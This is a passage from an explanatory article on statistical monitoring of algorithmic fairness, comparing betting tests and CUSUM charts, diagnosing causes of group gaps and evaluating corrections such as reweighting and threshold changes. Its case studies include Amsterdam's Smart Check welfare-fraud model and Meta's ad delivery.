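Each restart adds free money, so the chance of a false alarm is no longer limited to 5%. If the monitor runs long enough, it will usually raise one eventually. The employer instead gets a guarantee about the average wait for a false alarm, which statisticians call the average run length. An alarm threshold of $20 guarantees an average of only 20 pairs. Guaranteeing an average of 25,500 pairs, or eight and a half years, would require a threshold of $25,500. The 14-point gap would then take about 490 pairs, or two months, to detect, which is slower than 145 pairs but much faster than 1,200.

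Shin and colleagues note that the guaranteed threshold may be much higher than necessary, so an employer with enough past data to calibrate a lower one could detect the gap sooner. They also describe how to keep a lifetime limit on false alarms by giving later restarts less money, although this means that later changes take longer to detect.

### CUSUM charts

Restarting the bets produces a version of a much older method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart. It adds up small excesses that would not be convincing one at a time. For each period, the operator calculates

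new sum = old sum + (this period's gap − usual gap − allowance)

and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The allowance absorbs ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when the sum reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose the employer normally has no gap and chooses an allowance of 3 percentage points and a threshold of 10.

| Month | Gap in selection rates (points) | Gap minus allowance | Running sum |
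|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 | 12 (alarm) |

With 250 applicants from each group, a single month's gap has to be nearly 9 points to be significant at the 5% level. None of these months would be significant on its own, but the run of moderately large gaps sets off the alarm.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) lists two standard measures for such methods: the average run length before a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change. Raising the threshold increases both, so the employer has to consider both. With these settings, a fair screener would cause a false alarm about once every eight or nine years.

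### A clinical test of CUSUM

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, measured false alarms and detection delays in an audit of simulated medical risk models. They did 48 runs, using three generated sets of patients for each of 16 prediction tasks, such as diabetes and sepsis. In each run, they charted the equalized-odds gap between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance. This gap is the larger of two differences between the groups, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates. Each point covered 1,200 patients. They estimated the usual gap from the first eight points, and from the twentieth point they made the model miss more and more true cases in the disadvantaged group.

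They set the threshold at a multiple of the standard deviation of the early points, subject to a minimum.

| Threshold | Changes detected | Average delay if detected | False alarms | Average points per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | About 1,800 patients | 59 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | About 3,000 patients | 27 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | About 3,400 patients | 11 | 52 |

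The strictest threshold eliminated about four fifths of the false alarms, but it also led to three fewer detections and a longer delay. The delays are understated because they exclude the changes that the chart never detected.

The errors were also spread unevenly, which the averages don't show. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of patients, in five of its 16 runs. Seven of the eight missed changes came from another set, whose gap had varied most in the early points. The rule based the threshold on that variation, so the threshold was highest where the change was hardest to see. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could therefore get either constant false alarms or no alarms at all.

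Roy and colleagues recommend no default. They advise choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms first, then calibrating the threshold on the hospital's own patients and recalibrating it when that population changes. Their baseline had only eight points, and a longer one might have made the thresholds more reliable. Their simulation also made detection easier by supplying every patient's outcome without delay. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) had better results with CUSUM, which gave few false alarms and short delays in simulations of a cancer detector that became less sensitive for some subgroups.

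### Monthly tests, CUSUM and betting compared

The table uses the hiring example to compare roughly how quickly the three methods detect a gap. It assumes 250 applicants from each group every month and a gap that opens suddenly and then stays the same. The CUSUM chart has the settings given earlier. The monthly test has the same rate of false alarms as the chart, so it raises an alarm only when the gap in a single month reaches about 10.4 points. The betting test starts when the gap opens, uses the ideal stake, and has a 5% lifetime risk of a false alarm.

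| Selection rates | Monthly test | CUSUM | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 40% | 9.0 months | 5.2 months | 4.7 months |
| 45% and 38% | 4.5 months | 3.2 months | 2.4 months |
| 45% and 31% | 1.3 months | 1.4 months | 0.6 months |

CUSUM is most useful for small, persistent gaps. It has no advantage over a monthly test when the gap is large enough to stand out immediately. The betting figures are a best case, since a learned stake or a long fair period would slow the test. The betting test is fast on the large gap partly because it doesn't have to wait for the end of the month.

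Slow drift is harder to detect, and the choice of baseline then matters as much as the choice of test. If the gap grows by one point a month, an employer that compares each month only with the previous one may never notice, although the gap will have grown by 12 points after a year. CUSUM adds up these changes as long as the baseline stays fixed, but an employer that keeps updating the baseline will come to treat the drift as normal. The betting test also accumulates evidence of slow drift, but a long record of fair results beforehand delays detection.

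The methods also measure different things. CUSUM, as used here, shows whether the gap has grown since the baseline period, so it can miss a bias that was there from the start. The basic betting test checks for a departure from equality, so it would detect a constant gap. An employer could reasonably use both.

A monthly test is the easiest to explain, and judges in discrimination cases already rely on significance tests. A CUSUM chart is easy to read, but the employer must be able to justify its allowance and threshold. The betting test has a simple guarantee, that a fair system has at most a 5% chance of ever setting it off. Chugg and colleagues also describe an optional step that is harder to defend, in which a single random draw decides the result if an audit ends before the gambler's wealth reaches $20. At $8, the chance of an alarm would be 40%, so two auditors with identical data could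 reach opposite conclusions. Leaving the step out makes the test slightly less sensitive but doesn't affect its guarantee.

### Setting a tolerance

Even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant with enough data, so the employer needs to choose a tolerance, the largest gap it will accept without further investigation.

In the betting test, the gambler subtracts the tolerance from every result. For a tolerance of 5 points, the multiplier becomes

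1 + λ × (A's result − B's result − 0.05)

A second gambler makes the opposite bet, in case the screener favors group B. Because there are now two chances of a false alarm, each gambler has to reach $40 instead of $20. The employer can also test the four-fifths rule by using 0.8 × A's result − B's result in the bet. With the best stake in each case, the running example gives:

| What the employer wants to establish | Alarm threshold | Average number of pairs |
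|---|---|---|
| The screener favors group A | $20 | 145 |
| The gap is larger than 5 points, in either direction | $40 | 430 |
| Group B's impact ratio is below 0.8 | $20 | 900 |

Strong evidence of a four-fifths violation takes longer to gather, even though the actual ratio is 0.69, because four fifths of 45% is 36%, only 5 points above group B's rate of 31%. An employer that waited for that evidence would go on using the screener for more than three and a half months, although it could have detected a gap in less than three weeks. It makes sense to start looking for the cause at the earlier alarm.

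The tolerance also has to suit the selection rate. Five points is a modest difference when about half of applicants pass, but a five-point tolerance would also let a firm hire 5% of one group and nobody from the other. The employer should choose the tolerance before seeing the results, since otherwise it could pick one just above the gap it finds.

A tolerance can hide real deterioration. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) used a CUSUM chart with a tolerance of 0.1 to monitor 21 combinations of models and datasets after an attempt to make them fairer. The chart flagged nine almost immediately because the attempt had never brought their gaps below 0.1. Another five set off an alarm seven or eight steps after a simulated change began. The remaining seven never set off an alarm, including one model whose gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13, because that gap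 didn't exceed the tolerance by enough or for long enough.

A yes-or-no alarm also doesn't show how large the gap might be. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, built monitors that update an estimate of the bias after each decision and attach a margin of error. In one version, the margins hold at all times together, so the operator can check as often as it likes. The other version gives a weaker guarantee that applies to each moment separately. If the whole range within the margin of error is above the tolerance, that is evidence of a violation, and if it is all below, that is evidence of compliance. Otherwise, the operator needs more data.

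### Auditing with a limited number of queries

An outside auditor may have to reach one of these conclusions from a small number of queries, each of which submits a person's details to the system and records the response. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed a test for this situation that allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points. After each query, the auditor compares how well the results so far fit the best explanation with a gap above 5 points and the best explanation with a smaller gap. The auditor reports a violation if the first explanation fits about 16 times better, and compliance if the second fits nearly five times better. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the available people run out, the audit is inconclusive.

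The researchers ran the test 20 times in each setting on models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, comparing men and women. They used a standard benchmark called Adult and census data from California. These are the results for their more carefully trained model when the auditor saw only its yes-or-no decisions:

| Data and metric | Actual gap (points) | Average queries | Correct | Inconclusive |
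|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, selection rate | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| California, selection rate | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| Adult, true positive rate | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |
| California, true positive rate | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |

When the gap was far above the tolerance, the test used about 5% of the 4,000 queries that a fixed-size audit would have needed. Near the tolerance, it saved far fewer queries and often reached no conclusion. It rarely gave a wrong answer. It erred most on a hastily trained model whose gap in true positive rates was within the tolerance, reporting a violation in two of 20 runs.

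The fixed audit was correct at least 95% of the time in every setting, but part of that comparison is misleading. To measure true positive rates on the Adult dataset, the audit queried all 3,362 people who earned more than $50,000. The correct answer was calculated from the same people, so the audit could not be wrong in this case.

Access to the model's raw scores, before it converted them to probabilities, sometimes reduced the number of queries the auditor needed. The auditor needed 708 queries instead of 2,349 for selection rates in California, and 77 instead of 191 on Adult. But this version compares average scores and needs its own tolerance, so it doesn't directly test whether selection rates differ by more than 5 points. It also did worse on true positive rates in California, where most audits based on decisions reached a conclusion but those based on raw scores often did not. Pitsiorlas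 and colleagues borrowed their stopping thresholds from a simpler test and do not claim exact error rates, so an auditor who needs a guaranteed limit on false accusations would be better off with the betting version.

### FairMon

Some monitoring tools apply a tolerance directly to the observed rates, without a statistical test. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents one that lets an operator write a fairness condition in one line, such as a limit on the difference between two groups' selection rates. The software recalculates the rates as decisions arrive, plots them, and marks each violation in red. It can use the whole history or only a recent period, such as the last week.

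Like the four-fifths rule, a direct comparison of pass rates is easy to understand but unreliable when there are few decisions. Suppose the operator sets a limit of 10 points for a screener that passes 45% of both groups. After ten applicants from each group, the observed gap exceeds the limit about half the time. FairMon can reduce this problem by pulling each rate toward an expected value. If the operator gives that value the weight of 100 applicants, a chance gap of 30 points among the first ten in each group shrinks to less than 3. But a real gap of 14 points would then exceed the limit only after about 250 applicants from each group.

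Using the whole history also dilutes a recent change. If a 14-point gap appears after 1,000 fair decisions for each group, the overall gap passes 10 points only after another 2,500 decisions per group. A window of recent decisions shows the change sooner, but its estimates vary more by chance. *Online Fairness Auditing through Iterative Refinement* describes an earlier tool, AVOIR, that attaches probabilistic guarantees to fairness metrics and is designed to reduce the number of observations they require.

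Baumeister and colleagues applied FairMon to the Google Play Store's moderation decisions from December 2025. The data came from a public database in which the EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to explain such decisions. Software made more than 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share varied widely and often fell below 80%, but it approached 100% on weekends.

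They suggest that a post's language and the day of the week may affect moderation quality, possibly because the platform has too few human moderators who speak some languages. The weekend pattern suggests that staff schedules matter. However, the data don't show whether automated decisions were less accurate, and German posts may have differed from the others in content or number. The example shows that an outsider can monitor a platform continuously if the law requires the platform to publish its decisions in a usable form.

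### Monitoring many groups

More groups mean more comparisons, and more chances for a false alarm. Chugg and colleagues arrange the groups in a sequence and run a separate betting game for each neighboring pair. Six groups require five games, and the alarm threshold rises from $20 to $100. Because wealth grows exponentially, the number of pairs needed to detect a 14-point gap between neighbors would rise only from 145 to about 225.

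The order of the groups matters a lot, though. If the six selection rates are, in order, 45%, 42%, 39%, 36%, 33% and 30%, neighboring groups differ by only 3 points, and even the fastest game would take more than 4,000 pairs to detect a difference. An employer that compared every group with every other would run 15 games, each with a threshold of $300, and would detect the 15-point gap between the highest and lowest groups after about 240 pairs.

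*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) describes a further problem with monitors that run indefinitely. If the average wait for a false alarm is finite, an alarm will eventually come even when no group's results have changed. An operator who waits for that alarm and then reports the groups involved will be wrong about all of them, however long the wait. Such a monitor therefore cannot limit the share of false findings at every moment the operator might choose to report.

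They propose limiting that share based on the expected length of monitoring. An employer that plans to report within an average of 24 months, and accepts an expected 10% of false findings, would set the limit at 10% ÷ 24, or about 0.42% per month. One of their procedures requires less evidence from each group when several groups show signs of change. With ten groups, a group that changes alone must reach ten times the basic threshold, while five that change together must each reach only twice the basic threshold. In simulations with fixed dates of change, this procedure reported sooner and found more of the real changes than a CUSUM method adjusted for time. It also works when the groups' results are related, provided that each group's test remains valid when the operator can see all the others. The results are related if, for example, the employer compares every minority group with the same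 white applicants.

No correction can make up for a lack of data on a small group. In the simulated medical audit, Roy and colleagues found that the gaps for 12 of the 15 traits they tested were smaller than the audit could reliably detect. Differences by age averaged 11 points and were not significant for any of the 16 tasks, but the smallest age group had so few true cases that the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. Roy and colleagues recommend publishing the minimum detectable gap next to each result, so that readers don't mistake a lack of data for evidence of fairness.

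## How to find the cause and correct it

An alarm shows that a gap has probably opened, but the right correction depends on the cause. Group B's selection rate fell from 45% to 31% when a rival firm hired away qualified applicants, and it fell by the same amount when the screener failed to recognize a new certificate. The employer can repair the screener in the certificate case, but there is nothing to repair in the rival-firm case because the screener still works as it did at release.

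### The order of diagnosis

The operator should look for a data fault first, because every other check relies on the same records.

| Possible cause | What to check | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Stored inputs against the original applications, and blank or unrecognized values by group and date | One input changes abruptly while the others stay the same |
| Different people applying | The mix of inputs and recruitment sources within each group | Several inputs shift, but similar applicants turn out as well as before |
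| Different share qualified | Later results of people who passed, and of a sample who didn't | Fewer of those who pass are qualified, and few of those rejected are |
| Changed model | Old and new versions run on the same applicants | The versions give different selection rates |
| Biased target | People with equal scores, compared on an independent measure | At the same score, one group does better on that measure |
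| Human use of the output | The gap in the system's output against the gap in final decisions | The gap appears or widens after staff act |

The stored inputs can distinguish the rival-firm case from the certificate case, but selection rates and scores can't. If colleges have replaced the certificate, the old one nearly disappears from group B's applications, an unfamiliar value takes its place, and the other inputs don't change. If a rival has hired away qualified people, certificates become less common, and so does every other sign of a qualified applicant. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes the corresponding differences between groups. The rival-firm case resembles label shift, in which the outcome is more common in one group. The certificate case resembles presentation shift, in which the outcome is equally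 common in both groups but the people who have it look different in the data.

The later results of people who pass also help tell the two cases apart, but slowly. Of group B's passed applicants, 77% are qualified in the rival-firm case and 84% in the certificate case. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the employer would need results for about 300 people who passed, which would take four months at 250 group B applicants a month.

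An employer that has kept old versions of its model can check much more quickly whether an update caused the drop. Suppose the current version passes 31% of this month's applicants from group B. If the originally released version passes 45% of the same people, the update caused the drop. If the original also passes 31%, the applicants or their data have changed.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* tested a more formal method. It splits a model's loss of accuracy into a part due to a different mix of people and a part due to different outcomes among similar people. It then looks for subgroups that have lost more than a set amount of accuracy, and tests which inputs could explain the loss. The researchers tried it on a model that predicted unplanned returns to the hospital. They had trained the model at an academic hospital and moved it to one serving a different population. Accuracy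 fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that included about two fifths of the patients. One input, the number of emergency department visits, stood out in both parts of the analysis, which can mean that its definition has changed. The two hospitals had extracted the number differently. After the researchers corrected this, the different mix of patients no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup.

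A biased target can explain a gap that has existed since release, but it rarely causes a sudden change unless someone has redefined the target. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that a company can miss the bias if it tests its hiring filter only against the outcome the filter predicts.

Staff can also create a gap where the system has none. If the screener passes 45% of each group, but recruiters then invite 90% of the passing candidates from group A and 70% from group B, the final rates are 40.5% and 31.5%, and retraining the screener would not help.

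### Changing the target or the inputs

If the target is biased, the operator can train the model to predict something else. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. It predicted each patient's future costs. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally ill white patients, and at any given risk score they were considerably sicker. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers trained a model to predict future health conditions instead of spending. According to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*, this reduced the number of chronic conditions missed in Black patients from nearly 50,000 to 8,000.

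Most of the work in changing a model's target is collecting data on the new one, which may have a bias of its own. *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation* (Nazer, Zatarah and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of cancer records. Communities with frequent screening record more cancer, so a model that predicts recorded cases would direct still more screening to them.

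Repairing an input is the natural correction for a data fault. If the employer teaches the screener to treat the new certificate like the old one, group B's true positive rate returns to 80%. Someone first has to establish that the certificates are equivalent.

Removing an input can help when the model learned from biased records. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) imagines taking an application and changing only whether it appears to come from a man or a woman. If past ratings favored men, the difference between the model's two scores is

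difference under fair ratings + men's average advantage in the ratings × change in the apparent probability that the applicant is a man

Suppose the ratings favored men by 10 points. If the inputs imply a 90% chance that the male version came from a man and a 20% chance that the female version did, the biased ratings add 7 points to the difference. If the employer removes the most revealing inputs and the probabilities become 60% and 50%, the biased ratings add only 1 point. But the removed inputs may have helped predict performance, and the remaining ones can still reveal a good deal about gender in combination.

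### Reweighting and retraining

Reweighting leaves the records alone but changes how much each one counts in training. Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, give the standard formula for demographic parity:

weight = P(outcome) × P(group) ÷ P(outcome and group together)

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 people from each group, of whom 50% in group A and 30% in group B are qualified. Qualified people in group B get a weight of 1.33 and unqualified ones 0.86. In group A, qualified people get 0.80 and unqualified ones 1.20. Both groups are then 40% qualified in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to favor inputs that are common in group A. If the original difference was real, the model also loses some accuracy.

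A correction's effect on new applicants is hard to predict. Agrawal and colleagues tested reweighting and two methods that adjust a finished model's predictions. They ran nine experiments, each with 100 different splits of the data into training and test sets. In four, no method achieved full fairness on the test data, and some corrected models were less fair than the originals. A partial correction sometimes worked better than a full one, because a strict fairness requirement makes the result depend more on which records are in the training set.

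Retraining the whole model can also damage parts that worked. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* applied a model that predicted public health insurance coverage in Nebraska to Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised AUC from 0.69 to 0.73 but made predictions worse for some people. In the subgroup this hurt most, AUC was 0.42, compared with 0.66 after an update limited to the people and inputs the diagnosis had identified. The uncertainty ranges for those two figures overlap, but the limited update also had a higher overall AUC, at 0.75. Updates to the hospital models described earlier similarly widened some gaps.

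### Recalibrating scores and moving thresholds

Recalibration changes the probability attached to a score without retraining the model. If only a group's qualified share has changed, Asiaee and Aryan show that the exact correction is

new odds for a person = old odds for that person × (group's new odds ÷ group's old odds)

In the rival-firm case, an applicant from group B had even odds of being qualified at release and now has odds of 3 to 7. For those who pass, the odds were 8 to 1 and are now 24 to 7, or a 77% chance of being qualified. For those who are rejected, the chance has fallen from 18% to 9%. Both new percentages match the actual shares of qualified applicants.

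Recalibration makes the scores accurate, but it lowers them for group B. An employer that interviews everyone above a fixed probability would then select fewer people from that group and widen the gap. If the employer misdiagnosed the cause in the certificate case, it would estimate that 9% of group B's rejected applicants are qualified, when 35% are.

Changing the thresholds directly changes selection rates. In Asiaee and Aryan's simulated data, using separate thresholds for each group reduced the gap in selection rates from 10.6 points to 2.0, but it lowered accuracy by about 2 points and increased the equalized-odds gap from 2.9 points to about 15. In US hiring, separate thresholds may also violate the ban on adjusting test scores by race.

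### Whether a looser threshold repairs the screener

The employer has to pass 140 more people per 1,000 to bring group B's selection rate back to 45%. In the rival-firm case, a looser threshold might raise the true positive rate to 90% and the false positive rate to about 26%. The table compares this with two possible responses to the certificate problem. The figures for the looser threshold in that case are also invented.

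| Group B, per 1,000 applicants | Rival firm, looser threshold | Certificate, looser threshold | Certificate, input repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and passed | 270 (was 240) | 350 (was 260) | 400 (was 260) |
| Not qualified and passed | 180 (was 70) | 100 (was 50) | 50 (was 50) |
| True positive rate | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of passed applicants who are qualified | 60% | 78% | 89% |
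| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the certificate case, the looser threshold hides the fault. The impact ratio is perfect, but the screener still rejects 150 qualified people from group B, compared with 100 after fixing the certificate problem. If someone later makes that fix but forgets to reset the threshold, group B's selection rate will rise above group A's.

The rival-firm case is harder to judge. The looser threshold gives 30 more qualified people an interview but requires 140 more interviews. It also violates equalized odds, because the screener now rejects 20% of qualified applicants in group A but only 10% in group B. If the number of interviews is fixed, some people in group A will lose their places. Interviewers may notice that 40% of those who pass from group B are unqualified, compared with 11% from group A, and start to give less weight to a pass from group B.

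For a job interview, these drawbacks are modest, and an employer could reasonably accept them. For a loan, the 110 additional unqualified people would be likely to default, so the change could hurt many of the people it was meant to help. If biased reviews lowered group B's recorded qualified share to 30%, some of those 110 people are actually qualified, and the looser threshold does more good than the table shows. Asiaee and Aryan warn against using a change in the qualified share to dismiss legitimate concerns about fairness. But if the 30% figure is right, the looser threshold is a policy change rather than a repair. The employer might do better to recruit more qualified people from group B, which would raise the selection rate without changing either error rate.

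### A test of threshold changes in eight settings

In September 2026, Nithin Narla tested threshold changes more widely in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*. Post-processing means adjusting a model's output after training. Narla used ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the free software package Fairlearn that sets a separate threshold for each group. The tests covered eight settings, including criminal justice, consumer credit, farm loans, health care and education, with two or three kinds of model in each.

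| Gap in selection rates before the change | Models tested | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 7 to 9 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Less than 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Narla concludes that the tool mostly helps when the original gap is large and can do harm when it is small. The support for large gaps is stronger than the table suggests, because the five failures came from measurement problems. Four were in the criminal justice and income data, where the study measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups, even if those groups were very small. The criminal justice test set included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Among groups with at least 30 people, the gap narrowed for every model in both settings. The fifth failure was a model that had almost memorized its training records, so thresholds chosen on those records worked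 badly on new ones. With thresholds chosen on separate data, its gap fell from 24 points to less than 1 instead of rising to 36. However, five of the nine successes came from one law-school dataset that the study used twice.

The evidence of harm is weaker, because the three small gaps that widened grew by only 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points, and some of that could be due to chance. The study also offers little guidance for the hiring example, because none of its models started with a gap between 10 and 20 points.

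Correction sometimes narrowed the gap between groups but made predictions worse for all of them. In the consumer credit data, one model predicted default for borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as for those in the highest. After correction, the ratio was close to 1, but the share of borrowers the model flagged had risen from less than 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, twice the actual default rate. The tool had also switched to a different measure of accuracy, and Narla could not separate the effect of that switch from the effect of the fairness requirement. On the law-school data, three models reduced the gap by nearly the same amount, but one lost 1 point of accuracy and the others lost about 15.

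In the study's final stage, the CUSUM monitoring described earlier flagged nine corrections that had never met its 10-point limit. An ordinary before-and-after audit would have counted one of them, for an income model, as a success because the gap had fallen from 29 points to 19. Narla simulated corrections wearing off by moving each gap 60% of the way back to its original size, so the test can't show how often corrections wear off in practice.

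Meta's housing ads show how a continuous correction can reduce access. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, a 2022 settlement led to agreed targets for Meta's Variance Reduction System, and an outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checks whether Meta meets them. The system adjusts who sees an ad so that the audience more closely matches the people eligible to see it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) ran real ads and found that the system reduced disparities but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement allows this, since it lets Meta narrow a gap by showing an ad less. The loss was avoidable, because the researchers' own method reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

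### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An operator may be able to narrow a gap without losing accuracy. Training usually involves random choices, such as which records to use and in what order, so two runs can produce models that are equally accurate but have different gaps. The operator can set a minimum accuracy, train many models and, of those that meet the minimum, keep the one with the smallest gap. US firms have a reason to search for such models because less discriminatory alternatives can matter in disparate impact cases.

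Critics object that such a search could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a stopping rule. The firm decides in advance what training one more model costs and how much it values a smaller gap. It can stop when

expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ cost of a model ÷ value of a one-point reduction

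If a model costs $100 to train and the firm values each one-point reduction in the gap at $10,000, the firm stops when the next model would reduce the gap by no more than 0.01 points on average. The firm can't know that average, so the method calculates an upper limit on it that is very likely to hold whenever the firm stops. The firm could show this limit to a court as evidence that its search was reasonable.

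On credit and housing data, the benefit of training another model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. But this result covers only one way of training, so better data or a different target might still help. In the certificate case, retraining would do little if none of the models could recognize the new certificate.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

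Amsterdam tried several of these corrections in turn, then withdrew its system. The nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the case in 2025 with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The magazine's account is available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019. When someone applied for welfare, a caseworker decided whether to send the application to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's decision, flag fewer people and be right more often. It calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, such as assets and past benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs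 such as postal codes that could stand in for ethnicity.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labeled more than half of those cases as worth investigating, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. A council of welfare recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some inputs, but in March 2022 the council called for the project to end because it threatened people's rights.

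The city tested the first version on applications from the previous year. Investigators checked the people it flagged, with no consequences for them. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how much depended on the metric:

| Result of the first model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
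| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model was biased against Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalize wrongful flags as a share of everyone in the group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that standard, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

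The city then reweighted the training data. Among people whom investigators had found worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the rest. It did the reverse among people with nothing to investigate. This nearly eliminated the gap by nationality on stored applications, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap grew too. The city had not checked results for parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

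A live pilot followed in 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model screened all new applications from June to August in place of caseworkers. The magazine reports that the pilot began with a limited set of applications, which a caseworker also reviewed. Both report that the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was about as likely as they were to find a real problem.

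Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised. It found no clear explanation for the reversal. Chance may have contributed, since the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. If half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 16% of the time. If those rates were 20% and 24.4%, it would do so about 3% of the time.

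According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. Applications went back to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back to caseworkers also meant choosing a biased process.

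### Retesting on fresh data

Smart Check's reweighting had looked successful on stored applications, but such results often overstate how well a correction works. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, compare the problem to scientists trying many analyses and reporting only the one that worked. They trained four kinds of model on Boston mortgage data, using software meant to reduce the gap between men and women, and tested each on ten random divisions of the data. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, about 20 points, roughly twice that of the others. On its best division, its gap was less than 7 points, smaller than any other model's on the same data. A lender that looked only at that division would have chosen the model with the largest average gap as the fairest. In another test, a model's gap was 9 points in one part of Boston and 31 in another.

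Repeated correction has the same effect even when nobody intends to cheat. Suppose the employer tries 20 revisions of its screener, each with a true pass rate of 45% for group A and 40% for group B. It tests each revision on a different sample of 250 people from each group. Nearly nine times in ten, at least one revision will appear to have a gap of less than 1 point. That revision looks better only because of chance in its sample, so if the employer picks it, the 5-point gap will return with the next applicants.

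The remedy is to test the chosen model on applicants whose data was not used to choose it. If the model fails and is revised, the next test needs new applicants, because the first group's results have now influenced the choice. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) found that neural networks tuned for fairness on held-out data could still be unfair on new data. Making a network fairer on one trait could also make it less fair on another, as happened to parents in Amsterdam. The new test should therefore cover groups and metrics that the correction did not target. Black and colleagues want firms to announce their fairness tests in advance and record every analysis they run.

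A fresh test also needs enough people. With about 185 from each group, it would usually detect the full 14-point gap if it were still there, but detecting a remaining gap of 5 points would take about 1,500 from each group, or six months of applicants.

### Staged release and rollback

An operator can limit the damage from a bad correction by releasing it in stages. The employer can begin by running the revised screener alongside the old one without acting on the new results, much as Amsterdam did in its first test. This shows whom the new version would pass, but not how well applicants whom only the new version passes would perform.

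The employer can then use the new version for a randomly chosen share of applicants. Both groups of applicants come from the same labor market, so a recession or a rival firm won't distort the comparison. If the new version fully replaces the old process, as Lighthouse Reports says it did in Amsterdam, the employer loses this comparison. Using the new version for a small share of applicants is safer but takes longer. With 250 applicants a month from each group, reaching 185 per group would take more than seven months if 10% were assigned to the new version, and about six weeks if half were.

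Rollback means returning to the earlier version if the new one fails. The employer has to keep the old model, its threshold and the software that prepares its inputs, because the old model could behave unpredictably with new input software. The employer should also decide beforehand what result will trigger a rollback and who can order it. Otherwise, people who have spent months on a correction may keep asking for more time.

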